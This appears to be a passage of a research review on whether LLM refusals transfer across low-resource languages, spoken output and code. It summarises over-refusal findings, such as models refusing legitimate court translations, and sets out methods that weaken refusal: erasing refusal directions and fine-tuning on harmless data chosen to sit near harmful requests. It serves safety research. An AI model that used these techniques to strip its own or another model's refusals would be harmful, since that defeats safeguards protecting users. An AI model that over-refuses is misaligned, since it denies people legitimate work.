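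### Why similar geometry can produce different behaviour

Wang and colleagues compared the directions by cosine similarity, which ignores vector length, and found them close to parallel across languages. But a model's behaviour also depends on how far each request moves its activations along the direction.

For example, suppose a model refuses whenever a request reaches 5 along the refusal direction. In English, harmful requests average 8 and harmless ones 2. In a low-resource language, they average 4 and 1. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives a vector of length 6 in English and 3 in the low-resource language. Both vectors point the same way, so their cosine similarity is 1. But the model still answers the typical harmful request in the low-resource language, because 4 is below the threshold. Adding 2 along the refusal direction would raise that request to 6 and produce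 a refusal, while a typical harmless request would reach only 3.

Wang and colleagues found something like this in real models. The models' representations of harmful and harmless requests formed well-separated groups in English but overlapped more in other languages. The harmful requests that the models answered lay between the two groups. The team also calculated the average difference between the representations of answered and refused harmful requests. Adding this vector to the representations of requests that a model had refused made it answer 20% to 70% of them, and subtracting it from those of answered requests made the model refuse nearly all of them. A request's position between the two groups therefore seems to affect whether a model refuses it.

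Poor separation is an incomplete explanation, though. The team measured it with the silhouette score, which compares a request's average distance to its own group, $a$, with its average distance to the other group, $b$:

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

A score near 1 means that harmful and harmless requests are cleanly separated, and a score near 0 means that they overlap. In Llama 3.1, the average score was 0.50 for English, 0.22 for German and 0.32 for Yoruba. Llama complied with 83% of the harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% of those in German, even though its Yoruba score was higher. Wang and colleagues attribute the Yoruba score to harmful requests that are close to one another but not far from the harmless ones. If that is right, the score is a poor predictor of refusal in this model.

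A model could also fail at an earlier step, by not recognising that a request is harmful. *Minionese* describes a harmfulness signal that appears while the model reads the instruction, and a separate refusal signal that appears at the tokens just after it. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that the refusal direction in Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and major Indian languages, is nearly perpendicular to the axis for detecting harm at every layer. The refusal directions that Wang and colleagues studied come from the later step. Low refusal in a language could therefore mean that the model did not detect the harm, or that it detected it but did not refuse.

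### Where the transfer breaks down

Ivanova points out in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) that only one of the 14 languages in that study, Yoruba, is clearly low-resource. Ivanova repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language of Russia) and Tajik. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests the model complied with, first normally and then with each language's refusal direction erased.

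| Direction erased | English requests | Belarusian requests | Bashkir requests | Tajik requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 24.7 | 87.9 | 92.0 |
| English | 99.8 | 99.8 | 97.7 | 99.1 |
| Belarusian | 93.2 | 95.5 | 89.5 | 96.5 |
| Bashkir | 5.9 | 43.9 | 72.2 | 84.6 |
| Tajik | 33.2 | 71.9 | 88.6 | 92.0 |

The English direction worked in all four languages, and the Belarusian one worked nearly as well except in Bashkir. Erasing the Bashkir direction did almost nothing in English but made the model refuse more often in Bashkir.

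Raw percentages are hard to compare here, because compliance in Tajik can rise by at most 8 points. Ivanova therefore calculated how much of the remaining room each intervention used up:

$$\Delta = \frac{c_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{before}}}{1 - c_{\text{before}}}$$

With $c$ as the compliance rate, the English direction scores about 0.8 on Bashkir and 0.9 on Tajik, while the Tajik direction scores zero on Tajik. Ivanova concludes that directions from strongly misaligned languages do not reliably control refusal in any language, though the Tajik direction did raise compliance in Belarusian from 25% to 72%, a score of about 0.63.

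Transfer therefore looks graded, and it depends mostly on the language that supplies the direction. This is only weak evidence against a shared mechanism, because the Tajik vector may be a poor estimate of a direction that is clearer in English. Extracting a refusal direction requires requests that the model tends to refuse, and Qwen refused only 8% of the Tajik ones. When Ivanova added the English direction, the model refused many requests it had otherwise complied with, and compliance fell from 25% to 1% in Belarusian, from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik.

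The geometric evidence is mixed. At the layer from which Ivanova took the directions, the Bashkir direction was at a right angle to the English one. Their similarity peaked several layers later, and the similarity between Tajik and English peaked earlier, so comparing directions at a single layer can miss a resemblance. Silhouette scores tracked behaviour better than they had in Llama, falling from 0.36 in English to 0.17 in Belarusian and below 0.1 in Yoruba, Tajik and Bashkir.

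These results come from one model and from machine translations that no native speaker checked. Ivanova reviewed the translations using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, which probably worked least well for Bashkir. Compliance also included harmless replies. In Belarusian, the model failed to refuse about 24% of requests but gave a harmful answer to only 16%.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, offer the bleakest picture of models' internal safety signals. They studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful requests, then wrote a second version of each that suited local culture. For each language $\ell$, the team calculated a vector $r_{\ell}$ by the same subtraction and measured how much of the English refusal direction it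 retained:

$$\text{retained} = \frac{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\ell}}{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\text{en}}} = \cos(r_{\text{en}}, r_{\ell})\,\frac{\lVert r_{\ell} \rVert}{\lVert r_{\text{en}} \rVert}$$

Unlike cosine similarity, this measure takes length into account. In the invented example above, it would be 50% despite the perfect cosine. In the real models, it was below 10% for nearly every pair of model and language. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%, although Swahili in Mistral was at −7.4%. For literal translations into Hausa, it was between −1.6% and 1.0%.

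The vectors for literal and localised requests had cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.996, and both were far from the English direction, so local wording was not the main problem. Mistral answered one harmful Swahili request in fluent Swahili, so that failure, at least, was not due to poor comprehension.

But these figures describe how models represent prompts, so low retention does not measure how often they comply. The figures come from layer 16 only, whereas Wang and colleagues found the closest match between languages in Llama 3.1 around layer 12. The tokenizers also split Amharic into many fragments, the problem that vocabulary expansion is meant to solve, and this may distort the measurements. Oppong and colleagues also estimated the probability of standard refusal phrases, which averaged about 1%. This does not imply 99% compliance, because the models may refuse in other words or produce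 nonsense. Native speakers who read the outputs found repetition, corrupted script and sudden switches into other languages.

### What predicts transfer

Lemofouet and colleagues identify limited coverage of a language in pretraining as the main bottleneck. Shen and colleagues (2024), whose work they review, found that safety training mostly improves languages that were already well represented in pretraining. Safety training builds on what a model already knows of a language, so it has little effect when the model has barely learned that language.

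Ivanova's results fit this account. A common scale rates languages from 0 to 5 by the data and tools available for them. English is in class 5, Belarusian in class 3, Yoruba in class 2, and Bashkir and Tajik in class 1. Compliance rose in nearly the same order, from 5% to 25%, 62%, and about 90%. The number of speakers doesn't explain this order, since Yoruba has about nine times as many native speakers as Belarusian. Similarity to Russian may also have lowered compliance in Belarusian, so results from five languages are not enough to separate the effect of scarce data from that of linguistic distance.

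Lemofouet and colleagues name three other influences: a shortage of preference data from native speakers, tokenizers that fragment unfamiliar scripts and complex words, and later training on a new language, which erodes existing refusals. They do not estimate how much each contributes. Their review covered only publications in English, so it may have missed work by local researchers.

### The language of the reply

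Testing whether the output language itself affects refusal requires changing it while keeping the content fixed. Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, using 100 passages from Swiss criminal rulings, most of them about sexual offences. They prepared each passage in French, German, Italian and English, and asked models to translate or summarise it, varying the language of the passage, the instruction and the requested output.

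Llama 3.3 70B refused 13.6% of translations into French but only 1.9% into German. GPT-OSS-20B's refusal rate varied less, from 4.4% into English to 9.0% into Italian. These differences suggest that safety training is uneven across output languages and that the pattern differs between models. Writing the instruction in the language of the passage instead of the output language also multiplied the odds of refusal, by about 1.6 in Llama and 2.6 in GPT-OSS.

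These were legitimate requests from a court's daily work, so the refusals were over-refusals. All four languages are also well resourced. Still, the experiment shows that a model can treat the same content differently depending on the language it is about to write.

The other studies cannot separate the effect of the prompt's language from that of the reply's language. Wang and colleagues, Ivanova, Faruna and *How I Aligned Your Model* all changed the language of the prompt and did not fix the language of the reply. Oppong and colleagues changed the prompt and mostly measured activations before any reply. An experiment could separate the two effects by sending a harmful request in English and asking for the answer in Yoruba, then reversing the languages. If refusal dropped only in the first case, the output language would be the cause.

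### Training the pathways that languages share

If languages share a refusal mechanism that prompts in some of them rarely activate, researchers could try to strengthen the connection through training. Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Who Bridges Safety?* with Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They first located individual units in each model that contributed strongly to refusals but not to ordinary answers. They then looked for links between such units in neighbouring layers, counting two units as linked if they tended to activate together on harmful requests or if altering one changed the other. They call a set of these links a safety pathway. Some links appeared both in English and in another language.

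To test whether the shared links mattered, the team replaced the activations of the links' units with average values from harmless requests. The rate of unsafe answers rose from 31% to 53% in Llama and from 33% to 92% in Qwen3. Doing the same to an equal number of random links had almost no effect. In Qwen3, disabling the full pathways raised the rate only to 83%, even though they include the shared links. The pathways probably don't fully account for how the model refuses.

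To repair refusal in other languages, Miao and colleagues translated harmful English requests and their refusals into those languages. They trained on both versions but updated only the parameters in the English safety pathway, less than 1% of the model. On one translated benchmark, Llama's rate of unsafe answers fell from 48.6% to 1.4% in Swahili and from 40.1% to 2.1% in Bengali. On another, the Bengali rate fell less, from 49.5% to 10.8%. These tests also varied the language of the prompt.

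The team's analysis explains when an update to the English pathway should help another language. For a small training step of size $\eta$, the change in the other language's safety loss is roughly

$$\Delta L_{\ell} \approx -\eta\left(\nabla L_{\ell} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{en}} + \alpha \lVert \nabla L_{\ell} \rVert^2\right)$$

Here the gradients cover only the shared parameters, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the training data in the other language. The first term helps only if both languages need those parameters to move in similar directions. Sharing parameters is not enough, because the two languages could need opposite changes to them. The second term is the direct benefit of examples in the other language, and it is never negative.

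Both terms seem to matter in practice. Training Gemma on English data alone reduced unsafe answers on the second benchmark from 12.3% to 3.9%, and adding the translations reduced them to 2.3%. Qwen3's rate was 23.4% after training on English data alone and 8.3% after training on the mixture. Gemma also improved in languages that the team left out of training. Across five such languages, tested one at a time, its average rate on that benchmark fell from 10.1% to 3.9%.

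It is less clear how much the choice of pathway contributes. In Llama, training the safety pathway cut unsafe answers on the first benchmark from 20.9% to 0.9%, and training an equal number of random links cut them to 1.6%, so most of the reduction came from the multilingual refusals. The choice mattered much more in Qwen3, where the rate of unsafe answers on the second benchmark was 26.9% with random links and 8.3% with the safety pathway.

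The effect on over-refusal was small but varied by model. On XSTest, refusals of safe prompts fell from 0.8% to 0.4% in Gemma and from 6.4% to 4.0% in Llama, but rose from 1.6% to 5.6% in Qwen3. XSTest is in English, so these results are weak evidence of how the models handle harmless requests in Swahili or Bengali. The team also found almost no refusals on multilingual exam questions, but a model would be unlikely to refuse most of those anyway.

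*How I Aligned Your Model* used a broader form of training and measured over-refusal in many languages. Fine-tuning Olmo-3-7B on multilingual refusals and harmless answers cut unsafe replies from 21.5% to 4.3%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 2.7% to 28.4%. A further round of training on preferred and rejected replies lowered these rates to 2.9% and 19.8%. For Llama 3.1 8B, unsafe replies had fallen from 15.9% to 2.0% by the end of training, while over-refusal had risen only from 4.5% to 5.3%. But its GSM8K score fell from 84.0% to 68.5%, which the team thinks may be due to the quality of the general instruction data in the mixture.

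## Speech as an output

A model that speaks can decline a request in the same words it would write, so speech is a favourable case for carrying refusal over to a new output. The evidence on direct harmful requests is mostly encouraging. But in most tests, only the request changes from text to speech, and the researchers grade the words of the answer. These tests therefore measure how well a model refuses spoken requests much better than they measure how well it refuses when its own output is speech.

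### How a language model produces speech

One design treats sound as more tokens. An encoder cuts a recording into short slices and turns each slice into a vector $z$. The system then replaces $z$ with the number of the nearest entry in a fixed list of vectors, $c_1$ to $c_K$, called a codebook:

$$k = \arg\min_{j} \lVert z - c_j \rVert$$

The usual next step is to add these codes to the language model's vocabulary (Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security*). One network can then read and write sequences that mix text with speech, and a separate program converts its speech codes into sound. SpeechGPT and Spirit LM work this way.

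In the other design, the language model writes text and a speech decoder voices it. The simplest decoder is an ordinary text-to-speech program that receives only the text. Other decoders also receive the model's internal state, which can carry hints about tone and emphasis. In Qwen2.5-Omni, for example, a part called the Thinker writes the reply, and a part called the Talker speaks it using the Thinker's text and internal state.

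The second design inherits text refusals more directly. If the model writes a refusal with probability $R$, and the decoder reads a refusal out faithfully with probability $f$, the listener hears a refusal with a probability of at least

$$R \cdot f$$

With $R = 0.95$ and $f = 0.99$, that is about 0.94. The decoder doesn't need to be trained to refuse. It will voice a harmful answer just as faithfully, so failures to refuse also carry over into speech.

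A model that writes sound codes directly has no such guarantee. As with any added tokens, refusal carries over only if later training connected the codes to the internal state that leads to a written refusal. In practice the two designs overlap. Kimi-Audio, for instance, generates text and sound codes in parallel, so its text can guide its speech. The advantage of the second design is also inferred from how the systems work, and testing it would require building both kinds of speech output on the same language model.

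Discrete codes can also serve as input. In *JALMBench*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025) suggest that models that receive speech this way may inherit text safety better than models that receive continuous audio features, but both types had mixed results on 50 plain spoken requests.

### Separating what a model hears from how it answers

Let $R$ be a refusal rate with two subscripts, the first for the form of the request and the second for the form of the reply, where $t$ is text and $s$ is speech. The difference between an all-text and an all-speech conversation then has two parts:

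$$R_{tt} - R_{ss} = (R_{tt} - R_{st}) + (R_{st} - R_{ss})$$

The first bracket is the effect of speaking the request. The second is the effect of speaking the reply, and only this effect is a refusal gap for speech as an output.

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports an early test of whether a model's safety behavior in text carries over to speech. GPT-4o takes in and produces text, audio and images with a single network. OpenAI used a text-to-speech system to convert its existing written safety tests to audio, then played them to the model. GPT-4o answered in speech, and a text classifier graded a transcript of each answer. The model's answers were not unsafe in 95% of cases in text and 93% in audio. It avoided over-refusal in 81% of cases in text and 82% in audio, so it had not kept its safety score up by declining more harmless requests.

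A two-point difference is small, and OpenAI concluded that its work on text refusals had carried over to audio output. But the test switched both the request and the response to audio, so extra caution in speech could have offset a larger loss from hearing the request. OpenAI had also trained GPT-4o on audio, including on when to refuse, and some of the apparent transfer may come from that training. For example, it taught the model not to identify people by their voices, which raised the rate of correct refusals on such requests from 83% to 98%.

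OpenAI supplemented GPT-4o's refusals with a moderation model that checked transcripts of both the user's and GPT-4o's speech and could block a reply. OpenAI blocked requests for erotic or violent speech based on the transcript of the request. The company also saw anecdotal signs that safety weakened with poor recordings, background noise and echoes, and when someone interrupted the model. A test built from clean synthetic voices would miss these problems.

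Safety tests of spoken output remain rare. In *Safety and Fairness Gaps in Speech Models Across Languages*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2026) reviewed the documentation of 38 models that accept speech. They list the type of output covered by the safety tests of 13 models. Only Raon Speech's tests included spoken output, and the tests of the other 12 covered only text.

### Refusing spoken requests

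The studies in this group mainly measure the first bracket, $R_{tt} - R_{st}$. They compare answers to the same request in spoken and written form, using a text model or a word search to grade them.

In *VoxSafeBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models the same requests as text and as synthetic speech, in English and Chinese. DeepSeek-V3, a text model, graded the open-ended answers. The table shows how often each model refused directly harmful English requests, and how often it repeated or passed on private details, such as account numbers and passwords, when asked to. The leak figures combine both languages.

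| Model | Refused, text (%) | Refused, speech (%) | Leaked, text (%) | Leaked, speech (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 99.4 | 98.5 | 66.8 | 62.9 |
| MiMo-Audio | 93.3 | 94.3 | 81.2 | 74.9 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 98.0 | 98.2 | 72.6 | 69.5 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | – | 97.0 | – | 60.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3 | 92.2 | 68.5 | 89.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.5 | 92.1 | 23.9 | 77.7 |

The open models refused spoken requests almost exactly as often as written ones, and the two Gemini models refused spoken requests more often. Varying the speakers and adding background sounds changed these rates by less than a point. But Gemini 3 Pro leaked about three times as many secrets when the request was spoken. The open models leaked slightly fewer, though they leaked far more than Gemini 3 Pro when the request was written. The Gemini models also scored 4 to 25 points lower with speech than with text on questions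 about choosing between two equally qualified people from different social groups. GPT-4o-Audio has no text baseline, so these losses are evidence about Gemini rather than closed models in general.

Refusal of plainly harmful requests therefore seems to carry over better than other restraints learned in text. The leaks don't appear to result from misunderstanding, since Gemini 3 Flash recognised 98.0% of the spoken English examples of such secrets when asked directly but leaked 88.8% when asked to repeat or format them.

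Wang and colleagues found a similar gap between recognising a risk and acting on it when the words were harmless and only the sound signalled the risk. In one test, a child asks how to use a power drill. Qwen3-Omni identified the speaker as a child 90.0% of the time, but took this into account in only 0.5% of its answers. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 83.1% and 39.5%. When the team also stated in writing that the speaker was a child, Gemini 3 Pro responded appropriately 85.0% of the time. All the models had received a reminder that the voice and background might matter.

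### Real voices and six emotions

The results are less reassuring in RedVox, a benchmark that Savoldi and colleagues built from recordings of real people. The released part contains 26 voices in five European languages. In the speech condition, the person says something harmful and a written follow-up asks for help with it. One recording is "I want to buy an unregistered firearm", and the accompanying text asks how. In the text condition, the whole request is written. A third set pairs the same text with six seconds of silence or noise. GPT-5.5 graded the words of each answer as safe, controversial or unsafe.

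The team used a regression to estimate how each factor changes the odds of a controversial or unsafe answer. If the probability of such an answer is $p$, its odds are

$$\text{odds} = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

An odds ratio is the number by which a factor multiplies these odds. The ratios below come from the published estimates, with the last two recalculated to use text as the baseline.

| Comparison | Odds ratio |
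|---|---|
| Voxtral instead of GPT-realtime-2 | 29.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro instead of GPT-realtime-2 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3-Omni instead of GPT-realtime-2 | 3.7 |
| Spanish instead of English | 2.1 |
| Italian instead of English | 1.9 |
| French instead of English | 1.8 |
| Speech with a written follow-up instead of text | 2.6 |
| Text with a silent recording instead of text | 1.7 |

The odds ratio for German, 1.3, was not statistically significant. If 10% of answers to written requests are controversial or unsafe, the odds are 0.11. Multiplying them by the speech ratio of 2.6 gives 0.29, or a probability of about 22%. The choice of model matters far more than the form of the request.

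The figure for silence is the most surprising, because attaching a silent recording to the same written request makes a bad answer more likely. One possible reason is that a model's refusals depend partly on the prompt looking like the text prompts in its safety training. The speech figure is harder to interpret, because that test also splits the request between a recording and a written line.

RedVox and VoxSafeBench conflict less than they first appear to. The increase in RedVox was largest in Voxtral and Phi-4-Multimodal, two open models that VoxSafeBench did not include. Qwen3-Omni was mostly unaffected by audio in both benchmarks. RedVox also covers stereotypes as well as dangerous requests, and it counts controversial answers, so it detects lapses that a refusal rate would miss. An answer can also be safe without being a refusal. GPT-realtime-2 gave the fewest harmful answers, but 9.9%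 of its answers were harmless only because it had misunderstood the request.

A speaker's emotion can also affect the answer. *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used synthesised speech of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test set, in a neutral voice and in five emotions at three intensities. The team gave the audio to ten models, searched the text of their answers for refusal phrases, and used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer was unsafe.

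The effect was small in the models that were already fairly safe, except for MiniCPM-o 2.6, which gave unsafe answers to 3.3% of neutral requests, 8.0% of angry ones, and 16.9% of those in the angriest voices. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the rate stayed below 0.4% for every emotion. The most dangerous emotion varied between models. Feng and colleagues report that most models were least safe at medium intensity, but their figures show this for only five of the ten.

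The two scoring methods gave very different results for SALMONN 7B, an older model. When requests were spoken instead of written, the share of answers without a refusal phrase rose from 20% to 87%, but the share of unsafe answers rose only from 24% to 28%. Most of the answers that replaced refusals evidently did not give harmful help, so a study that counted only refusal phrases would have greatly overstated the loss of safety.

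### Fine-tuning on harmless speech

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusal in text models. Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026), in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, found that fine-tuning on harmless recordings can do the same in audio models. They fine-tuned three models that differ in how sound reaches the language model. Audio Flamingo 3 compresses its audio encoder's output through a small network called a projector. Kimi-Audio uses two encoders, one of which turns speech into discrete codes. Qwen2.5-Omni passes its encoder's output on almost unchanged.

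Most of the results come from SD-QA, a set of 6,083 spoken factual questions in 11 English accents. The team trained on the whole range of questions and also on those that most resembled harmful requests. To select them, they converted every harmless question and every harmful request into a vector. With $b_i$ as the vector of harmless question $i$ and $h_j$ as that of harmful request $j$, they ranked the questions by the distance to the nearest harmful request:

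$$d_{\min}(i) = \min_j \left(1 - \frac{b_i \cdot h_j}{\lVert b_i \rVert \, \lVert h_j \rVert}\right)$$

The vectors came from several encoders. One represented the meaning of a transcript, another mainly represented the sound of the voice, and each model's own audio encoder captured some of both. After training, the models heard the 520 AdvBench requests in a synthetic voice. They answered in text, and a classifier graded each answer as harmful or not. The table gives the percentage graded harmful.

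| Training data from SD-QA | Kimi-Audio | Audio Flamingo 3 | Qwen2.5-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6 | 7.7 | 0.2 |
| Random 25% | 5.4 | 13.9 | 5.2 |
| Random 75% | 32.7 | 24.6 | 11.0 |
| Closest 25%, by meaning | 87.1 | 20.2 | 9.4 |
| Closest 25%, by the model's own encoder | 58.1 | 14.8 | 30.1 |
| Farthest 25%, by meaning | 3.3 | 3.3 | 5.2 |

Even random harmless questions usually made the models less safe. The questions closest to harmful requests were often far more damaging, although nothing about them looks suspicious. For example, the encoder placed a question about when scientists developed the polio vaccine very close to a request for instructions on hacking a company's network.

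The most damaging kind of closeness differed between models. Selecting questions by the sound of the voice raised Qwen2.5-Omni's rate to 23.5% but lowered Audio Flamingo 3's to 2.9%. Roh and colleagues attribute this to the architectures, since a projector may discard vocal detail that a direct connection preserves. This is plausible, but they tested only one model per architecture, so other differences between the models could also be responsible.

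The 87.1% is the highest of a set of results that varied widely. Training Kimi-Audio on the closest half of the questions instead of the closest quarter gave 27.5%, and a random half gave 2.9%, which is lower than before any training. Adding café noise to the closest quarter gave 1.0%. On SafetyBench, a broader set of 939 harmful prompts, the model that reached 87.1% rose only from 14.2% to 26.3%. Two other sets of harmless recordings barely affected Qwen2.5-Omni. Training on a set with written reasoning raised the rate on AdvBench by less than one point in both models tested on it.

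To test whether audio itself was responsible, the team trained two of the models on transcripts of the same questions. With the closest quarter by meaning, Audio Flamingo 3's rate of harmful answers to spoken requests fell to 2.1% after training on text but rose to 20.2% after training on audio. Training on audio was not always worse, since Qwen2.5-Omni's rate was 16.4% after text and 9.4% after audio.

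### Detecting harm and refusing

Roh and colleagues argue that the fine-tuned models still detect harm but no longer act on it. To measure the tendency to refuse, they calculated a refusal direction for each of two original models by comparing requests the model had refused with requests it had answered. They then projected each fine-tuned model's activations onto the corresponding direction. In one of the last layers of Audio Flamingo 3, the average projection dropped from about 186 to 34 after training on the closest quarter, and to about 8 after training on the closest three quarters. Training on transcripts of the closest quarter left the projection almost unchanged.

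In Qwen2.5-Omni, the projection dropped from about 310 to 37. But the original model had answered only one of the 520 requests, so its refusal direction depends on the peculiarities of that one example. The result for Audio Flamingo 3, which had answered 40 requests, is more reliable.

The evidence for continued detection is indirect. Training left the audio encoder frozen, so the same features still reached the language model. But those features describe sound, and recognising a harmful intention presumably depends largely on the language model, which did change. A direct test would be to train a probe to separate harmful from harmless requests and apply it before and after fine-tuning. When Wolf and colleagues used such a probe on unusually split text, they found that detection had weakened along with refusal.

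Another result makes it more likely that the models still recognise harmful requests. Adding a written instruction to refuse such requests reduced harmful answers on AdvBench from 65.6% to zero in a badly affected version of Kimi-Audio, and from 30.1% to 0.6% in one of Qwen2.5-Omni. To follow that instruction selectively, the models almost certainly needed to recognise which requests were harmful. The refusal rate for harmless requests under the same instruction would show whether they were selective or had started to refuse nearly everything.

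Loss of general ability does not explain the damage. After fine-tuning, Kimi-Audio lost about five points on a set of reasoning questions, Audio Flamingo 3 lost about four, and Qwen2.5-Omni gained slightly.

All of these grades are for text. In Qwen2.5-Omni, however, the fine-tuning altered only the Thinker, and the Talker has no refusal training of its own. If the Thinker writes a harmful answer, the Talker will probably read it aloud.

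### What a transcript leaves out

A transcript records the words of a spoken reply but not the voice, tone or background sound. During testing, GPT-4o occasionally began to imitate the user's voice. The transcript of such a reply could look normal, and could even be a polite refusal.

OpenAI scored the audio itself when testing for voice cloning. It trained GPT-4o to use a few preset voices and added a classifier that monitors the model's speech in real time and ends the conversation if the voice changes. In internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation. Its precision was 96% in English and 95% in other languages, so about one alarm in 20 to 25 was false. A false alarm cuts off a harmless conversation, and a transcript would not record it as a refusal. OpenAI also built filters to block music and, in the first limited release, instructed the model not to sing.

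Tone is harder to score. OpenAI restricted erotic and violent speech partly because it may be more evocative than the same words in writing, and its testers worried that false claims would be more persuasive in an emotional voice. In an experiment on political opinions, clips voiced by GPT-4o had 78% of the effect of clips recorded by people, and spoken conversations with the model had 65% of the effect of conversations with a person. These results are mildly reassuring, but they only compare the model's speech with human speech. Measuring what the voice adds would require giving other participants the same words in writing.

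### Advice given by voice

Safety also includes what a model volunteers. In *Not the Same Protector*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared how four assistants respond to a distressed person who has hit their head after someone pushed them down the stairs. Each assistant received the same account of about 120 words, typed into its text interface or played to its voice interface. They collected 30 replies from each and coded the words for five kinds of protective response, including clear advice to seek medical care.

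| Assistant | Medical advice, text | Medical advice, voice | Median words, text | Median words, voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 30 of 30 | 25 of 30 | 217 | 76 |
| Gemini | 30 of 30 | 25 of 30 | 404 | 44 |
| GPT | 30 of 30 | 21 of 30 | 118 | 113 |
| Grok | 30 of 30 | 10 of 30 | 388 | 42 |

Every assistant gave the advice less reliably by voice. The drop is clear for Grok but less certain for Claude and Gemini, where it is five replies out of 30.

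Very short spoken replies, which leave things out, could account for much of GPT's drop. Lee and colleagues reject shorter replies as a full explanation, mainly because GPT's spoken and written replies had nearly the same median length. But some spoken replies were much shorter than any written one. The spoken replies ranged from 16 to 231 words, while the written replies were never shorter than 95. The spoken replies with medical advice had a median of 140 words, and those without it had a median of 26.

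A third condition offers better evidence against length as the explanation. The team also sent the recordings directly to the models through their developer interfaces, except for Claude, which received a transcript and measurements of the voice. Gemini's replies were then about as short as in its voice app, with a median of 45 words, and all 30 advised medical care, so a short reply can include the advice. But the developer interface ran a different version of Gemini, so both the model and the setting had changed.

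The study compares whole products in only one scenario, and both the request and the reply changed from text to speech. GPT's replies also came from a version of ChatGPT designed for work tasks. GPT's voice interface was more protective in at least one respect, since 15 of the 30 spoken replies included a question about whether the user was safe or hurt, compared with only 4 of the 30 written replies.

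## Code and tool calls

Programs and tool calls are ordinary text, sometimes between special markers, so a model can always write a refusal instead. If it fails to refuse, missing vocabulary can't be the reason. Unlike prose, programs and tool calls are instructions that a computer executes. A script can encrypt someone's files, and a tool call can send money or, in some systems, move a robot.

Tool calls show a refusal gap, although part of it comes from simply having tools in the prompt. The evidence on code is harder to interpret because, although small open models comply with many requests for harmful programs, researchers do not seem to have paired those requests with equivalent requests for prose explanations.

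### Training on code

Training a model on harmless code can weaken its refusals in text. *Unforgotten Safety* first trained Llama 2 7B to refuse, using 10,000 harmful and harmless prompts, and then trained it on 10,000 ordinary Python tasks. The resulting model gave unsafe answers to 46.4% of harmful requests, averaged over three benchmarks. The rate was 66.0% when maths problems replaced the Python tasks, and 6.2% when film reviews did.

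The most reliable repair was to keep rehearsing the old behaviour. The team stored 500 safety prompts $x$ together with the scores $z$ that the safe model had assigned to each token. During the code training, they penalised the new model $f_\theta$ for drifting from those scores:

$$L = L_{\text{code}} + \lambda\, \lVert f_\theta(x) - z \rVert^2$$

This reduced unsafe answers to 0.5%, but the model solved 18.9% of the programming problems in HumanEval instead of 20.7%. When a tenth of the training data was harmful, 1.7% of answers were unsafe, compared with 86.9% after ordinary training. But in that test the repaired model refused 16.1% of safe prompts that sounded dangerous, while the ordinary one refused 0.9%.

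Llama 2 had received only brief safety training here, which may have been unusually easy to undo. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) instead fine-tuned eight finished chat models, producing 138 versions. In their main experiment on seven models, a small coding dataset raised compliance with harmful requests by at least 10 points in 15 of 21 training runs, with a median rise of 15 points. Two datasets of general instructions did so in 21 and 18 runs, each with a median rise of 22 points. Code therefore seems to weaken refusal no more than other harmless data does, and possibly somewhat less.

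Cao and colleagues also ran the test that was missing from the work on audio models, which is to check whether a fine-tuned model still detects harm. They trained a probe on each original model to separate harmful from harmless requests, froze it, and applied it to the fine-tuned versions. They measured separation as the distance between the average probe scores of the two groups, divided by the spread within them:

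$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\sigma}$$

At the last token of the request, every fine-tuned model kept between 97% and 113% of the original separation, even one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. A few tokens later, at the end of the chat template just before the reply, the models whose refusal had weakened kept a median of 38%, compared with 87% for the others. Benign fine-tuning evidently leaves information about harm in place but disrupts how the model turns it into a refusal. A probe can show only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

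### Asking for harmful programs

Older refusal rates for direct requests for malicious code are alarmingly low but hard to compare. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of thirteen prompt sets, reports results from RMCBench, a 2024 benchmark on which 11 models refused 28.7% of requests. They refused 40.4% of requests made in words and 11.5% of those that came with existing code to work on.

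Young and Moody (2026), in *Code as a Weapon*, argue that such figures often mix prompts that ask for a working program, such as a keylogger, with prompts that ask how keyloggers work. They pooled 6,675 prompts from eight collections and had five language models label each one. The majority label was code for 4,748 prompts and knowledge for 1,923. An earlier panel, with no models in common, had given the same label to 94% of the prompts that both panels saw, so the distinction seems fairly robust. One of the collections consists of 1,377 innocent-looking developer requests designed to make models insert links to scam sites. Refusing these would look like over-refusal to any user, so a refusal rate is a poor measure for them. Young and Moody do not report how models respond to their prompts.

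In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five small open models on three sets of harmful requests related to code. The table shows the percentage of requests that each unmodified model complied with.

| Model | RMCBench | HarmBench (cyber) | MalwareBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 25.8 | 8.1 | 30.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.0 | 25.3 | 78.1 |
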